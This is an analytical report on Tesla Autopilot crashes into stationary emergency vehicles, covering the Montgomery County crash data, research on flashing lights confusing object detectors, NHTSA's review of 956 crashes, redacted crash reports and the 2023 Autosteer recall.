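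### Montgomery County, Texas: 150 warnings

At about 1:15 a.m. on February 27, 2021, several deputy constables and a police officer had stopped a driver in the right-hand lane of the Eastex Freeway in Montgomery County, north of Houston, and were searching his vehicle with a police dog. Two police SUVs with flashing lights blocked the lane, according to Fields and colleagues. Click2Houston's *Several officers, 1 civilian injured after suspected intoxicated driver strikes patrol vehicle* (2021) reported that day that a 2019 Model X on Autopilot hit a patrol vehicle and set off a chain reaction involving two more patrol cars and a civilian vehicle.

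Government Technology's *Several Houston Area Cops Sue Tesla Over Autopilot System* repeats early reports that one deputy was pinned between an SUV and a bridge wall, and that the detained man was thrown under a patrol vehicle and suffered a head injury. The constable's office called its deputies' injuries minor, but the officers' lawsuit describes serious injuries and permanent disabilities. The Tesla's driver, who was drunk, was unhurt. He pleaded guilty to aggravated assault that September.

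Reporters later obtained dashcam video and part of the car's data log, and described them in The Wall Street Journal's August 2023 video *Exclusive Tesla Footage Suggests Reasons for Autopilot Crashes*. According to the transcript on VoiceTube, the driver set off just before 12:30 a.m. and switched on Autopilot about four minutes later, at 64 mph. The first message to put his hands on the wheel came less than two minutes later, and two more followed within the next minute. He received 150 of these messages during the drive and complied with every one. Autoblog (2023) reported that all 150 came within 34 minutes, or about one every 14 seconds.

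The driver at Williston had received seven messages in 37 minutes. By the time of this crash, Tesla had made its cars prompt drivers to hold the wheel far more often, and the drunk driver in this case touched the wheel far more often as a result. The strike-out rule did not stop him, presumably because it applied only when drivers ignored messages and he ignored none. A rule that counted every message could have locked him out within the first few minutes.

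For most of the trip, the car detected traffic without trouble. About 15 minutes in, it recognized a vehicle 120 yards ahead. Twenty minutes later it detected another merging 70 yards ahead and tracked it until that vehicle drove off. Near the end, the Tesla approached emergency vehicles at the side of the road, which Autopilot did not treat as obstacles because they were outside its lane. The 150th message appeared around then, and the driver touched the wheel again. Seconds later the dashcam showed police cars blocking the lane, but the log contains no sign that the software had detected them.

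According to the Journal, the car first detected something in its path 2.5 seconds and 37 yards before the impact. Autopilot then tried to slow the car and disengaged, and the car hit the police vehicles at 54 mph. The Journal did not report a collision warning.

Those two figures are inconsistent. At 60 mph, a car covers 37 yards in about 1.3 seconds and about 73 yards in 2.5 seconds. Hard braking at 0.9 g stops a car from 64 mph in about 50 yards. If the car had 2.5 seconds, it had room to stop, and the weak braking was as much a failure as the late detection. If it had only 37 yards, it would still have hit the police cars at about 33 mph with the best possible braking.

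The officers claim in their lawsuit that the Tesla was going about 70 mph and that automatic emergency braking never came on. If they mean the speed at impact, the log contradicts them, and it also shows at least an attempt to slow. Tesla blames the driver, and it has a point. A man that drunk was dangerous in any car, and police noted that he had swerved in his lane several times. He might have crashed sooner without Autosteer. In November 2025, Electrek's *Tesla settles another lawsuit over Autopilot crash, 4th since losing first trial* described the officers' case as close to trial.

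The settlement in that headline concerned a crash in November 2020, almost certainly the Houston crash on NHTSA's list. At 2:40 a.m., a Model Y on Autopilot hit one of three constables' vehicles that were blocking lanes of Interstate 10 after an earlier accident. Tesla's lawyers alleged that the driver, James Tran, had been drinking at a casino and had dozed off. They argued that he was the sole cause of his injuries and that he had no expert to show otherwise. Tesla settled days before the trial.

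### Whether flashing lights hide a car from a camera

The Model X in Montgomery County had both radar and cameras. Radar has trouble telling a parked vehicle from a sign or a bridge, so the car had to rely mostly on its cameras. Experts who watched the footage for The Wall Street Journal thought the police lights had created a hazy image that the software probably did not recognize as a stopped vehicle. At least six of the eight crash reports the newspaper obtained from NHTSA's investigation involved flashing lights.

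Researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel and the Japanese company Fujitsu tested whether lights could have this effect. Their first version, released in 2024, used five dashcams sold with driver-assistance features, made by HP, Pelsee, Azdome, Imagebon and Rexing. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) added the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 and a camera from another Level 2 system by an unnamed maker.

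The researchers used the cameras only to record video, then ran the recordings through four widely used open-source object detectors: YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. Each detector draws a box around every object it finds and gives the box a confidence score between 0 and 1. Driving software ignores any box that scores below a set threshold.

In the main test, the Tesla camera filmed a white Honda Civic with red and blue emergency lights on its roof, for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 seconds with them on. The detectors' scores for the car held steady above 0.9 with the lights off but fluctuated with them on, dropping below 0.4 for three of the detectors. SSD scored the car 0.98 in one frame and 0.03 in another, in which the lights were flashing.

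Feldman and colleagues found that the confidence score rose and fell with the flashing lights. The swings were strongest at about 1.3 cycles per second, and a light sensor aimed at the same lights recorded the same rhythm. At 65 mph, a car travels about 73 feet during one cycle. The researchers also tried three programs that track an object from frame to frame, which could in principle fill the gaps, but these did not make up for the lost detections.

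The effect varied with the conditions. In one comparison, Faster R-CNN scored the car below 0.4 in about 20 percent of frames with red and blue lights, but a set of blue lights made little difference. The effect was worse in darkness, where the lowest score was 0.59, compared with 0.95 in a daylight video. This fits NHTSA's remark that most of the crashes happened after dark, although the Tesla in Culver City hit the fire truck at 8:40 in the morning.

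Lowering the threshold would let the software keep the car in view through the dips, but it would also admit more false positives. The researchers proposed a different fix, which they called Caracetamol, after the painkiller paracetamol. It processes each frame in four steps:

1. A neural network removes the glare of the flashing lights from the image.
2. A copy of the detector, retrained on night scenes with artificial flashes added, looks for vehicles in the cleaned image.
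3. The original detector looks at the untouched image, so that the system keeps everything it would have found anyway.
4. A final layer combines the two sets of detections.

On real videos of emergency vehicles from YouTube, the cleaning and retraining raised YOLO's average confidence from 0.50 to 0.71 and its lowest score from 0.18 to 0.59. Faster R-CNN's average rose from 0.63 to 0.81, nearly all of it from the retraining. SSD's average rose only from 0.49 to 0.56. The cleaning step took about 5 milliseconds per frame on a desktop graphics card, which is fast enough for driving. All of these confidence scores are for vehicles that were really there. The researchers did not report how often the fix would detect a vehicle where there was only a light, and a carmaker would need that figure before letting the detector trigger the brakes.

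None of this shows that Tesla's software failed in this way. Feldman and colleagues had Tesla's camera but not its detector, and they wrote that their findings might not match the real causes of the crashes. On their web page for the 2024 version, they wrote "We do not know" in answer to whether the effect explained the sixteen crashes. They had no explanation for the radar's failure either.

The experiments also covered only short distances, up to 30 meters, which a car at 65 mph travels in about one second. Stopping from that speed takes about 50 meters with full emergency braking and about 85 meters at TACC's 0.5 g limit. To stop in time, the software has to detect the stationary vehicle from farther away, where it appears much smaller in the image. The effect could be stronger or weaker at those distances.

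Ben Nassi, one of the researchers, explained why he suspected the lights in a WIRED article reposted by Ben-Gurion University as *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car's Automated Driving System*. He argued that the type of vehicle cannot be the cause, because police cars, ambulances and fire trucks have different shapes and sizes. But the struck vehicles were also all stationary, and many stood in or next to a traffic lane at night. NHTSA had also built its list by looking for emergency scenes, so flashing lights would be common on it even if they did no harm. Teslas on Autopilot also hit a highway barrier at Mountain View, a parked Chevrolet at Key Largo and an unlit police vehicle at Laguna Beach, so flashing lights are not necessary for this kind of crash.

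The Montgomery County log does not establish whether flashing lights delayed detection. The car detected ordinary vehicles at 70 and 120 yards and the police cars much later, but at least one of the ordinary vehicles was moving, and radar detects moving vehicles far more easily than stopped ones. A fair comparison would need a stopped car without flashing lights, in the same lane and at the same hour.

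NHTSA told the researchers that it knew of "some advanced driver assistance systems" that had not responded properly when emergency lights were flashing, but it did not name Tesla. Tesla replied that "adversarial modifications to the environment" fell outside its program for reporting software flaws. That phrase is a poor description of a police car with its lights on, although the researchers had also warned that attackers could exploit the effect.

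### The emergency-light update

Flashing lights can also help a detector trained to look for them. On August 31, 2021, early in its investigation, NHTSA (2021) asked Tesla in an 11-page letter how its cars detected flashing lights, flares, cones, reflective vests and vehicles parked at an angle to shield a crew, as the fire truck in Culver City had been. It also asked how darkness affected detection, and how much road testing and simulation Tesla required before releasing new software versions.

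In late September, before its answers were due, Tesla sent some of its cars an update designed to detect emergency lights in the dark. When the software detected them with Autopilot on, it alerted the driver and changed the car's speed. According to Electrek, the owner's manual now stated that the car "detects and slows down for emergency vehicles’ lights at night".

This approach avoids part of the detection problem because the software can respond to the lights without first recognizing the vehicle that carries them. Flashing lights ahead are reason enough to slow down, and a false positive does little harm if the car slows only modestly. But the update had obvious gaps: as described, it would not have helped in daylight, and the description did not mention flares or cones.

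Tesla had not filed a recall for the software update when NHTSA (2021) wrote to it again on October 12. The agency told Tesla to state whether it intended to file one and, if not, to give its technical or legal reasons. Under federal law, a manufacturer has five working days to notify NHTSA once it knows, or should know, of a safety defect. NHTSA wrote that this duty also applies when a company fixes the defect with an over-the-air software update.

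In the letter, NHTSA also asked whether the update would have changed the timing or outcome of each crash on its list. This was harder for Tesla to answer safely, because saying yes would concede that the cars had lacked something that could have prevented injuries, while saying no would mean that the update did not solve the problem NHTSA was investigating.

Tesla could reasonably have argued that improving its software did not amount to admitting a defect. If every safety update counted as an admission, carmakers would have a reason to hold back useful software. But a recall, unlike a quiet update, puts the problem and the remedy on the public record and lets NHTSA check afterwards whether the remedy worked. In its letter, NHTSA also asked which cars could not receive the update, and a recall would have obliged Tesla to deal with those cars if they had the same defect.

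Tesla's answer does not appear to be public. Carrier Management (2021) reported that Tesla partially answered the August letter by the October 22 deadline and asked NHTSA to keep the entire response confidential. NHTSA's file on the engineering analysis, *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), lists the agency's letters and memos about confidentiality, but none of Tesla's replies. The file links two later recalls to the case, one for how FSD Beta handled intersections and speed limits and one for weak safeguards against misuse of Autosteer. It shows no recall for the emergency-light update.

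It is also unclear whether the update worked. The January 2022 crash at Desert Center is the only one on the list that clearly came after the update, but NHTSA did not state whether that car had the new software or whether the truck had flashing lights. In any case, a drop from several crashes a year to one in a few months would involve too few crashes to judge by.

### The last eight seconds

When NHTSA upgraded the case in June 2022, it published its first findings on what the cars and drivers did just before the sixteen crashes. Forward collision warning came on immediately before impact in most of them, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact.

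The systems therefore had some ability to detect the scenes, but they reacted very late. At 65 mph a car covers 95 feet in a second. Even full emergency braking over that distance would only slow it to about 40 mph, and no driver can take over usefully in less than a second. Without the 30-second window in NHTSA's reporting rules, crashes like these could go uncounted.

In the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds before impact. A car at 65 mph travels about 760 feet in that time, more than twice the distance an attentive driver needs to stop.

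NHTSA had more detailed data for eleven of the crashes, and in none of them did the driver brake or steer away between five and two seconds before impact. Once the brakes are on, a car braking at 0.7 g from 65 mph stops in about 200 feet, a distance it would cover in 2.1 seconds without braking. A driver who began braking that hard from that speed at least two seconds before impact would have stopped in time or hit the obstacle at no more than about 15 mph.

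All eleven drivers had their hands on the wheel, according to the cars' own measurements. (The Culver City car can't be one of the eleven, because it had detected no torque on the wheel for almost four minutes.) NHTSA reported that only two had received an alert about their engagement in the last five minutes, and that four had received none since they last switched Autopilot on. The man in Montgomery County, who received 150 messages, was an extreme case. The typical driver on the list had met the monitoring system's requirements without being prompted, then drove into a lit-up emergency scene that had been in view for several seconds.

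This is stronger evidence against steering-wheel torque as a measure of attention than any single crash. Tesla could reply that the drivers at Williston and Culver City had kept their hands off the wheel against instructions, but these drivers had followed the instruction that the car enforced. In *An investigation into 16 Tesla ‘Autopilot’ car crashes just got more serious* (Krisher, 2022), Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, says that cameras aimed at the eyes are not a complete answer either, because people can look at the road without taking it in.

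NHTSA also reviewed a wider set of 191 crashes that involved Autopilot, FSD or one of their features, and found much the same. It set aside 85 because another vehicle or other outside factor contributed, or because there was too little information. In about half of the remaining 106, the main factor was that the driver did not respond when needed or responded ineffectively. In about a quarter, the main factor was that the driver used the system on roads or in weather that the manual warned about. Detailed logs existed for 43 of the 106 crashes, and in 37 of those the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second. That figure is less informative than the one for emergency scenes because some drivers may have grabbed the wheel only when they saw the crash coming.

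Tesla usually argued that these drivers had misused the system, but NHTSA repeated that foreseeable misuse does not rule out a defect. The agency said the engineering analysis would examine how far Autopilot itself undermined the driver's supervision, and it later reviewed 956 crashes.

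## What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA opened its engineering analysis EA22-002, "Autopilot & First Responder Scenes", in June 2022, covering an estimated 830,000 cars. When the agency closed it on April 25, 2024, the analysis covered 2,031,220 cars and was titled "Autopilot System Driver Controls". The emergency-scene crashes that prompted the inquiry were by then a small part of it, and the published findings are far more about drivers than sensors.

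Over those two years, NHTSA questioned Tesla and other makers of Level 2 systems, met Tesla's staff to discuss particular crashes, and had its staff try out Teslas and competing cars. NHTSA's public file on the case also lists a special order from July 2023, a formal demand for information about driver monitoring. But most of the published evidence comes from a review of 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on.

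### Sorting the crashes

NHTSA reviewed the crashes in two batches. The first had 446 crashes from early 2018 to August 2022, which investigators studied in depth using event data recorders, data logs and video from the cars' cameras. The second had 510 crashes from the following year, which Tesla reported under the Standing General Order. For these, investigators relied mainly on Tesla's written narratives and obtained video and logs for only some. For the others, they looked at what material Tesla said it held and assigned a confidence level to their assessment. NHTSA's published tables don't include those levels.

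| Result of the review | First batch | Second batch | Total | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal collision | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Loss of traction | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Unnoticed override of Autosteer | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| Set aside: another vehicle at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 | 4 |
| Set aside: too little information | 66 | 65 | 131 | 4 |
| Set aside: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 31 | 50 | 81 | 7 |
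| Set aside: FSD Beta | 15 | 60 | 75 | 1 |
| Set aside: other | 0 | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| All | 446 | 510 | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA set aside 489 crashes and based its findings on the other 467. In its closing report, it gave four reasons for doing so: too little data, another vehicle at fault, Autopilot not in use, and no connection with the investigation. None of these clearly describes the 75 crashes with FSD Beta, which had its own investigations.

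The exclusions probably favored Tesla. An attentive driver can sometimes avoid a crash that another vehicle causes, so some of those 165 crashes might have belonged with the frontal collisions. Of the 29 fatal crashes, 16 fell outside the three main groups. NHTSA's figure of "at least 13" fatal crashes therefore covers only those in which the agency thought foreseeable misuse had played an apparent role, not all fatal crashes on Autopilot up to August 2023.

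NHTSA reported similar conclusions from the second batch, but the mix of crashes was quite different. Frontal collisions made up 57 percent of the crashes it kept from the first batch and 31 percent from the second, while losses of traction rose from 21 to 43 percent. Cars with newer software may have hit fewer obstacles. Or NHTSA may have learned of the earlier crashes because they were severe, and compulsory reporting then brought in more cars that had slid into a barrier without badly hurting anyone. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

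### The frontal collisions

In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path. This group includes the crashes at emergency scenes and at least one crash into a crossing trailer, at Warrenton. It also includes all 13 fatal crashes among the 467, which killed 14 people. NHTSA gives 49 injuries for the whole group, but its table lists the same number for the 143 crashes in the first batch alone, so the agency probably did not count injuries in the other 68.

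For 109 of those 143 crashes, investigators had enough data to measure how long before impact the hazard would have been visible to an engaged driver. The last column below is based on the assumptions used for the earlier crashes: a car at 65 mph, a stationary obstacle, a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 0.7 g.

| Hazard visible for | Crashes | Share | An attentive driver at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
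| 10 s or more | 19 | 17% | Stops in about a third of the distance |
| 5 to 10 s | 40 | 37% | Stops |
| 2 to 5 s | 42 | 39% | Stops if the hazard is visible for at least 3.6 s |
| Less than 2 s | 8 | 7% | Hits at 57 mph or more |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. On these assumptions, that is enough time to stop from speeds up to about 107 mph, so speeding would rarely change the result. These crashes also weaken NHTSA's 2017 reasoning, which called distractions of more than seven seconds uncommon.

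The 42 crashes in the middle row are harder to judge. Some of those drivers could have stopped, but a driver with only two seconds would have slowed from 65 to 57 mph, which removes less than a quarter of the energy. NHTSA wrote in its closing report that an attentive driver would have had adequate time to "avoid or mitigate the crash" in all 211 frontal collisions. The measurements cover only about half of those collisions, and they don't support that claim unless even a slight reduction in speed counts as mitigation.

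A driver may also see an object before recognizing it as a hazard. At Williston, the truck was in view for about seven seconds but probably in the car's path for only two and a half. A reviewer who has watched the end of the video knows which truck to look at, unlike a driver in traffic. Hindsight matters much less for a fire truck parked in the lane, which is a hazard from the moment it can be seen. NHTSA did not separate crossing vehicles from stationary ones in its table, so nobody can tell how many of the 59 cases depend on hindsight. Even if every driver had needed three extra seconds to recognize the danger, the 19 with ten seconds or more would still have had time to stop.

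NHTSA also used recorders and logs to determine how drivers responded in 135 incidents. In 82 percent, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash. In 78 percent, the driver did not steer away or did so only in the last second. NHTSA did not report how many drivers were in both groups, but these percentages imply at least 60 percent, or 81 drivers, who neither braked nor steered away until the last second, if at all. Braking at 0.7 g for a full second slows a car by only about 15 mph.

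These percentages do not show how often drivers on Autopilot fail to react. A driver who looks up and brakes in time usually doesn't crash, so NHTSA's sample leaves out most of the drivers who were paying attention. Late braking is probably also common in serious frontal crashes without Autopilot, but NHTSA gave no figure for comparison. The logs do show that most of these drivers did almost nothing to avoid the obstacle, and that in many cases they had several seconds to react.

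Besides the Warrenton crash, NHTSA described one in North Carolina in March 2023, in which a 2022 Model Y travelling at highway speed hit a child who had just got off a school bus. A helicopter took the child to hospital with serious injuries. NHTSA judged from public information that an attentive driver would have seen the bus and the child, and could have avoided the crash or made it less severe. A stopped school bus is a strong reason to slow down even before anyone steps out.

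### Wet roads and canceled steering

The 145 losses of traction mostly happened on wet or slippery roads. The car left its lane almost at once, often hitting a barrier. Watching the road helps less in these crashes because few drivers can recover a car that is already spinning. The driver's earlier mistake was using Autosteer on a road where Tesla advised against it, which the software allowed.

In the other 111 crashes, the driver had turned off Autosteer, apparently without realizing it. Turning the steering wheel hard enough cancels Autosteer but leaves Traffic-Aware Cruise Control on, so the car holds its speed with nobody steering. Of the 55 such crashes in the first batch, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. Engineers call it mode confusion when a driver believes the system is in one state but it is in another.

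The way Tesla monitored drivers may have made this mistake easier. A driver had to apply some force to the wheel to satisfy the torque sensor, but too much force canceled the automatic steering. A driver who had got used to tugging the wheel in response to a message, without looking up, might not notice that the car had started to drift.

### NHTSA's explanation

NHTSA assumed that a Level 2 system will meet situations it cannot handle, so it examined whether the driver would be ready and did not conclude that Autopilot's failure to detect obstacles was the defect. It found that Tesla had combined a "weak driver engagement system" with "permissive operating capabilities". Autopilot was easy to turn on, worked in many places and steered steadily, so drivers came to trust it, and the checks on their attention were too weak to counteract that trust. When the software did not recognize an obstacle,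 neither the car nor the driver reacted, and the car hit it at close to full speed.

On NHTSA's account, a system that drives well most of the time can be more dangerous when it fails, because drivers who seldom have to correct the car have less reason to keep watching. The danger comes from combining reliable steering with weak monitoring, and it would be smaller if the car steered badly or checked the driver's eyes. NHTSA's account also explains why the crashes continued on newer hardware, because drivers had usually met the monitoring system's requirements before they crashed.

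NHTSA had asked manufacturers how their systems detected emergency scenes, but it did not publish how many of the 211 obstacles were stationary, how many crashes happened in the dark, or how often automatic emergency braking came on. The analysis is good evidence that driver monitoring was inadequate, but it can't show how many of the crashes better perception systems would have prevented.

### How other systems compared

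To judge whether Tesla's design was unusual, NHTSA requested information from twelve other manufacturers in 2021 and later compared their systems with Autopilot on the road. The agency looked at how strongly each system controlled the car, where it would operate, what it could detect, how it kept drivers engaged, how easily it turned on, and what it was called. NHTSA concluded that Tesla was an "industry outlier".

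The most concrete difference between Autopilot and the competing systems NHTSA tested was in the steering. If a driver turned the wheel a little, perhaps to give a truck more room, Autopilot resisted, and if the driver kept turning, Autosteer shut off. The driver then had to turn it back on, which NHTSA thought could discourage drivers from taking part in the steering. The competing systems gave way, paused their lane centering and resumed it by themselves. This design also avoids much of the mode confusion behind the 111 override crashes, because lane centering resumes without the driver having to notice that it had stopped.

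NHTSA also criticized the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver is not in control. Other makers generally used words such as "assist", "sense" or "team", which suggest that the driver and the car work together. This seems the weakest part of the comparison, because NHTSA wrote only that the name "may" lead drivers to trust the system too much and published no test of its effect. The driver at Culver City stopped watching the road despite having understood that the name was inaccurate.

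NHTSA's comparison is less convincing because the agency did not name the competing cars, score them or report how often their drivers failed to react. The NTSB later found that overreliance contributed to two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, which suggests that other designs at best reduce the problem.

### Crashes without a crash rate

NHTSA counted 467 crashes but published no mileage for calculating a crash rate, so its review can't show whether Autopilot makes driving safer or more dangerous overall.

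NHTSA could find a defect without showing that Autopilot increases crashes overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Autopilot prevents 300 crashes a year in which a tired driver would have drifted off the road, and causes 200 in which an inattentive driver hits a parked vehicle. It then reduces crashes by 100 a year. But if better driver monitoring would prevent half of the 200 without affecting the 300, the weaker monitoring still leads to 100 avoidable crashes a year. NHTSA's review supports the claim that particular crashes were avoidable and that Autopilot's design had made them more likely. Tesla's published safety rates don't address this claim because they concern only Autopilot's overall effect on crashes.

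Even the number of Autopilot crashes is uncertain, because NHTSA found some that Tesla's telemetry had missed. Tesla's cars send crash data over the cellular network, so the data get through only if the car has a signal and the crash has not damaged the antenna. Tesla mostly receives these data for crashes that set off a pyrotechnic device, such as an airbag, a seat belt pretensioner or the mechanism that lifts the hood to protect a pedestrian. According to federal data for 2021, only 18 percent of police-reported crashes involved an airbag deployment.

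Multiplying the count by five or six would overcorrect for this, because people use Autopilot mostly at highway speeds, where a larger share of crashes set off airbags, and Tesla also learns of crashes from customers, police and lawsuits. The gap probably affects the findings on driver behavior as well as the total. A driver who brakes late and bumps a stopped car at 8 mph may not trigger an airbag, while one who never brakes almost certainly will. Tesla's data therefore tend to overrepresent drivers who did nothing, so the 82 percent figure may be too high for frontal crashes on Autopilot in general.

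Telemetry also raises Tesla's count relative to those of other makers, but NHTSA wrote that this did not fully account for Tesla's larger numbers. It said it had considered not only report counts but also the circumstances of the crashes, including how long each hazard was visible and how the driver and car behaved. That is a reasonable defense of the defect finding, but it again leaves the size of the difference unknown.

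Nearly all of this evidence reached NHTSA through Tesla. Of the 467 crashes, the closing report lists only 12 as owner complaints, while 259 came from Tesla and 421 from Standing General Order reports or the press, with many crashes counted in more than one category. The Key Largo lawsuit shows a risk of relying on a company's account of what data it has. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the missing data in that case were on a chip from the car. Nothing suggests that Tesla withheld data from EA22-002, but NHTSA would have had difficulty detecting it if it had.

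### Tesla's reply

NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla in meetings between October 16 and December 4, 2023. On December 5, Tesla decided to recall the cars. The company wrote in its recall report to NHTSA that it was acting to resolve the investigation "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". It did not specify which parts it disputed.

NHTSA nevertheless wrote that its analysis "aligns with Tesla's conclusion". Both statements are defensible because the two sides agreed on a narrow point. Tesla accepted that in certain circumstances Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", but repeated that the driver is responsible for the car. In Tesla's view, some drivers misuse a sound product and the company could do more to stop them. In NHTSA's view, the product had encouraged the misuse by giving drivers an impression of its abilities that its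 safeguards did nothing to correct. The recall did not require Tesla to accept NHTSA's view.

### Redacted crash reports

NHTSA's investigators could read Tesla's narratives of the crashes, but the public cannot. Several news organizations tried in 2026 to work out what the reports contain. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (2026) combined NHTSA's current and archived data and counted 3,763 Tesla crashes involving driver assistance, about 85 percent of the industry's total. Tesla blacked out the narrative in 99.9 percent of them as confidential business information. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs.

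May 2026 was the record month, and the 826 crashes in the first half of that year were 73 percent more than in the same period of 2025. Electrek acknowledged that a growing fleet driving more miles on these systems would have more crashes even if each mile were getting safer. Tesla also redacts the software version, so outsiders can't separate Autopilot from FSD or check whether a car had a particular update. Nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA could repeat the analysis of the 956 crashes on the thousands reported since.

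A few fields in the redacted reports remain public, including the city, month, vehicle, speed before the crash and time of day. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* used these to match reports with deaths that local news had covered as ordinary accidents. In Moraine, Ohio, for example, Tesla had reported a fatal crash between a 2024 Model X and a motorcycle at 00:09 Coordinated Universal Time, which is 8:09 p.m. in Ohio. Police had put a fatal motorcycle crash there at about 8:15. Electrek found that it was the only one in Moraine that month, so the match is convincing, although local reports had described the car only as a sedan.

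By October 15, Electrek had matched nine fatal crashes to news reports. In four of them, the Tesla had left the road or crossed a median. Electrek reported that one of these cars was traveling at 104 mph in Clute, Texas, on what Tesla's report classed as a street. Three others happened at intersections. None of the nine was a collision with a crossing trailer or a parked emergency vehicle, but reporters could match only crashes that had made the news, so the list is weak evidence of which types are most common. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further matches in November.

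In the remaining two crashes, almost the reverse of the one at Culver City, another vehicle hit a stopped Tesla. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that a 2020 Model 3 stopped in a lane of Interstate 4 in Florida on the evening of October 6, 2025, and a truck hit it. Another 2020 Model 3 stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 a.m. on October 31, and a pickup hit it from behind. Both Tesla drivers died. Tesla's reports confirm that driver assistance was engaged and give the cars' speed as zero.

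The cars may have braked for something that was not there. They may have stopped because the driver did not respond to warnings, the outcome Christopher Hart of the NTSB had worried about after Williston. Or the driver may have taken over and stopped the car within the 30-second reporting window. The narrative in each report would probably show which explanation is right, but Tesla has redacted it in both.

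When The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the redacted data, Tesla argued that rivals could use it to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, according to The Drive. The argument is plausible, because anyone with the version numbers could count the crashes for each release. But safety researchers would need those numbers to find out whether an update had worked. Publication might also help Tesla. In 2026, the company removed the redactions from all 17 of its robotaxi crash narratives, and Electrek, which campaigns for Tesla to release its data, found that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes.

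Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA in June to explain why it allows the redactions. Their letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026) also urged the agency to require manufacturers to report miles driven, which are needed to calculate crash rates and were missing from EA22-002.

A federal court in Washington had already sided mostly with Tesla in the Post's lawsuit on March 25, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), a digest of public-records rulings. The court allowed NHTSA to withhold Tesla's narratives and version numbers as confidential commercial information, partly because the agency had routinely granted Tesla's requests for secrecy and the company had come to rely on that. The court was not persuaded that releasing the operational design domain field would cause harm, and it wanted more information about drivers' privacy before ruling on exact crash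 locations. If the Post obtains those two fields, outsiders could use them to count the crashes on roads with cross traffic, but not to determine why a car had failed to brake.

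## The December 2023 Autosteer recall and the crashes that followed it

On December 12, 2023, Tesla filed recall 23V-838 with NHTSA. It covered 2,031,220 cars, nearly every Tesla in the United States with Autosteer, and Tesla estimated that all of them had the defect. The remedy was an over-the-air software update.

### What Tesla declared defective

According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), the defect was that in certain circumstances Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". "Controls" here means the warnings, attention checks and restrictions meant to keep the driver supervising. The filing lists three ways misuse could lead to a crash: the driver may be unprepared to intervene, may not notice that Autosteer has switched off, or may not realize that the car is somewhere Autosteer works poorly. These roughly match the frontal collisions,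 unnoticed overrides and losses of traction in NHTSA's crash review.

Tesla listed the faulty component as "all versions of Autosteer" that preceded the update and reported no cause. It did not list as a defect the software's failure to detect crossing trailers or parked vehicles. This mattered because a recall obliges a manufacturer to fix only what it has declared defective, so Tesla only had to make misuse harder. If it had declared detection defective, it would have had to make the cars recognize a trailer or a stopped fire truck more reliably, which may not have been possible on the oldest cars because they had only one forward camera.

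NHTSA and Tesla negotiated the recall in meetings that autumn, where they discussed the agency's tentative conclusions, its expectation of a voluntary recall, and Tesla's proposed software changes. Tesla was already offering these changes when it decided on December 5 to hold a recall. It began installing the new software in cars on the production line at midday on December 7, and filed the recall on the fifth working day after its decision, the last day the law allowed.

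Tesla recalled the cars without accepting NHTSA's analysis. This got new software into most of the cars within months, while a court fight over a recall order could have taken years. But the chronology in the recall filing lists no test of the proposed remedy, and NHTSA began to question the remedy publicly less than five months later.

Tesla also reported nine warranty claims from 2021 to 2023 that might be related to the defect. NHTSA had counted 467 relevant crashes. Warranty claims are a poor way to find a defect like this one, because a driver who stops watching the road has no broken part to repair.

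### Five changes to the software

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla dated May 6, describes the remedy in more detail than Tesla's filing does.

| Problem | Tesla's change | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers don't notice that Autosteer is off | An option to turn Autopilot on with one pull of the stalk, so that overriding the steering also cancels TACC | Off by default on cars already on the road, and drivers can reverse it |
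| Drivers can use Autopilot off-highway | Stricter attention requirements on the approach to traffic controls | Does not prevent use off-highway |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | More monitoring just after the driver turns it on | Tesla later changed the settings |
| Drivers stop paying attention during a trip | A one-week suspension after three or five strikeouts | The number depends on whether the car has a cabin camera |
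| Alerts are easy to miss | Larger text, placed higher on the center screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

NHTSA described only the one-pull setting as optional. With the older setting, the driver pulled the stalk twice, and overriding Autosteer left Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (TACC) on. With the one-pull setting, an override cancels both, and the car starts to slow. If it slows at 0.15 g, a plausible figure for a Tesla with nobody pressing the accelerator, it loses about 10 mph in three seconds. The driver can feel this slight deceleration without looking at a screen.

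This option is a good way to deal with mode confusion because it removes the confusing state instead of adding another warning. But most owners probably didn't benefit unless they looked for it in a menu, and NHTSA's testers found that a driver could change the setting while driving. The option also makes Autopilot quicker to turn on, and NHTSA had said that drivers trusted Autopilot too much partly because it was easy to engage.

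The attention requirements near traffic controls, such as stop signs and traffic lights, would have done little to prevent crashes into crossing trailers. At Williston and Delray Beach, the Tesla drivers were not approaching a light or stop sign. Tesla also promised in its filing to add checks during other use away from controlled-access highways, but NHTSA listed only the checks near traffic controls. Those checks were more relevant to the Key Largo crash, where George McGee ran a stop sign. But his hands had satisfied the steering-wheel sensor for the last 20 seconds before the crash, so a stricter check would have had to measure something else.

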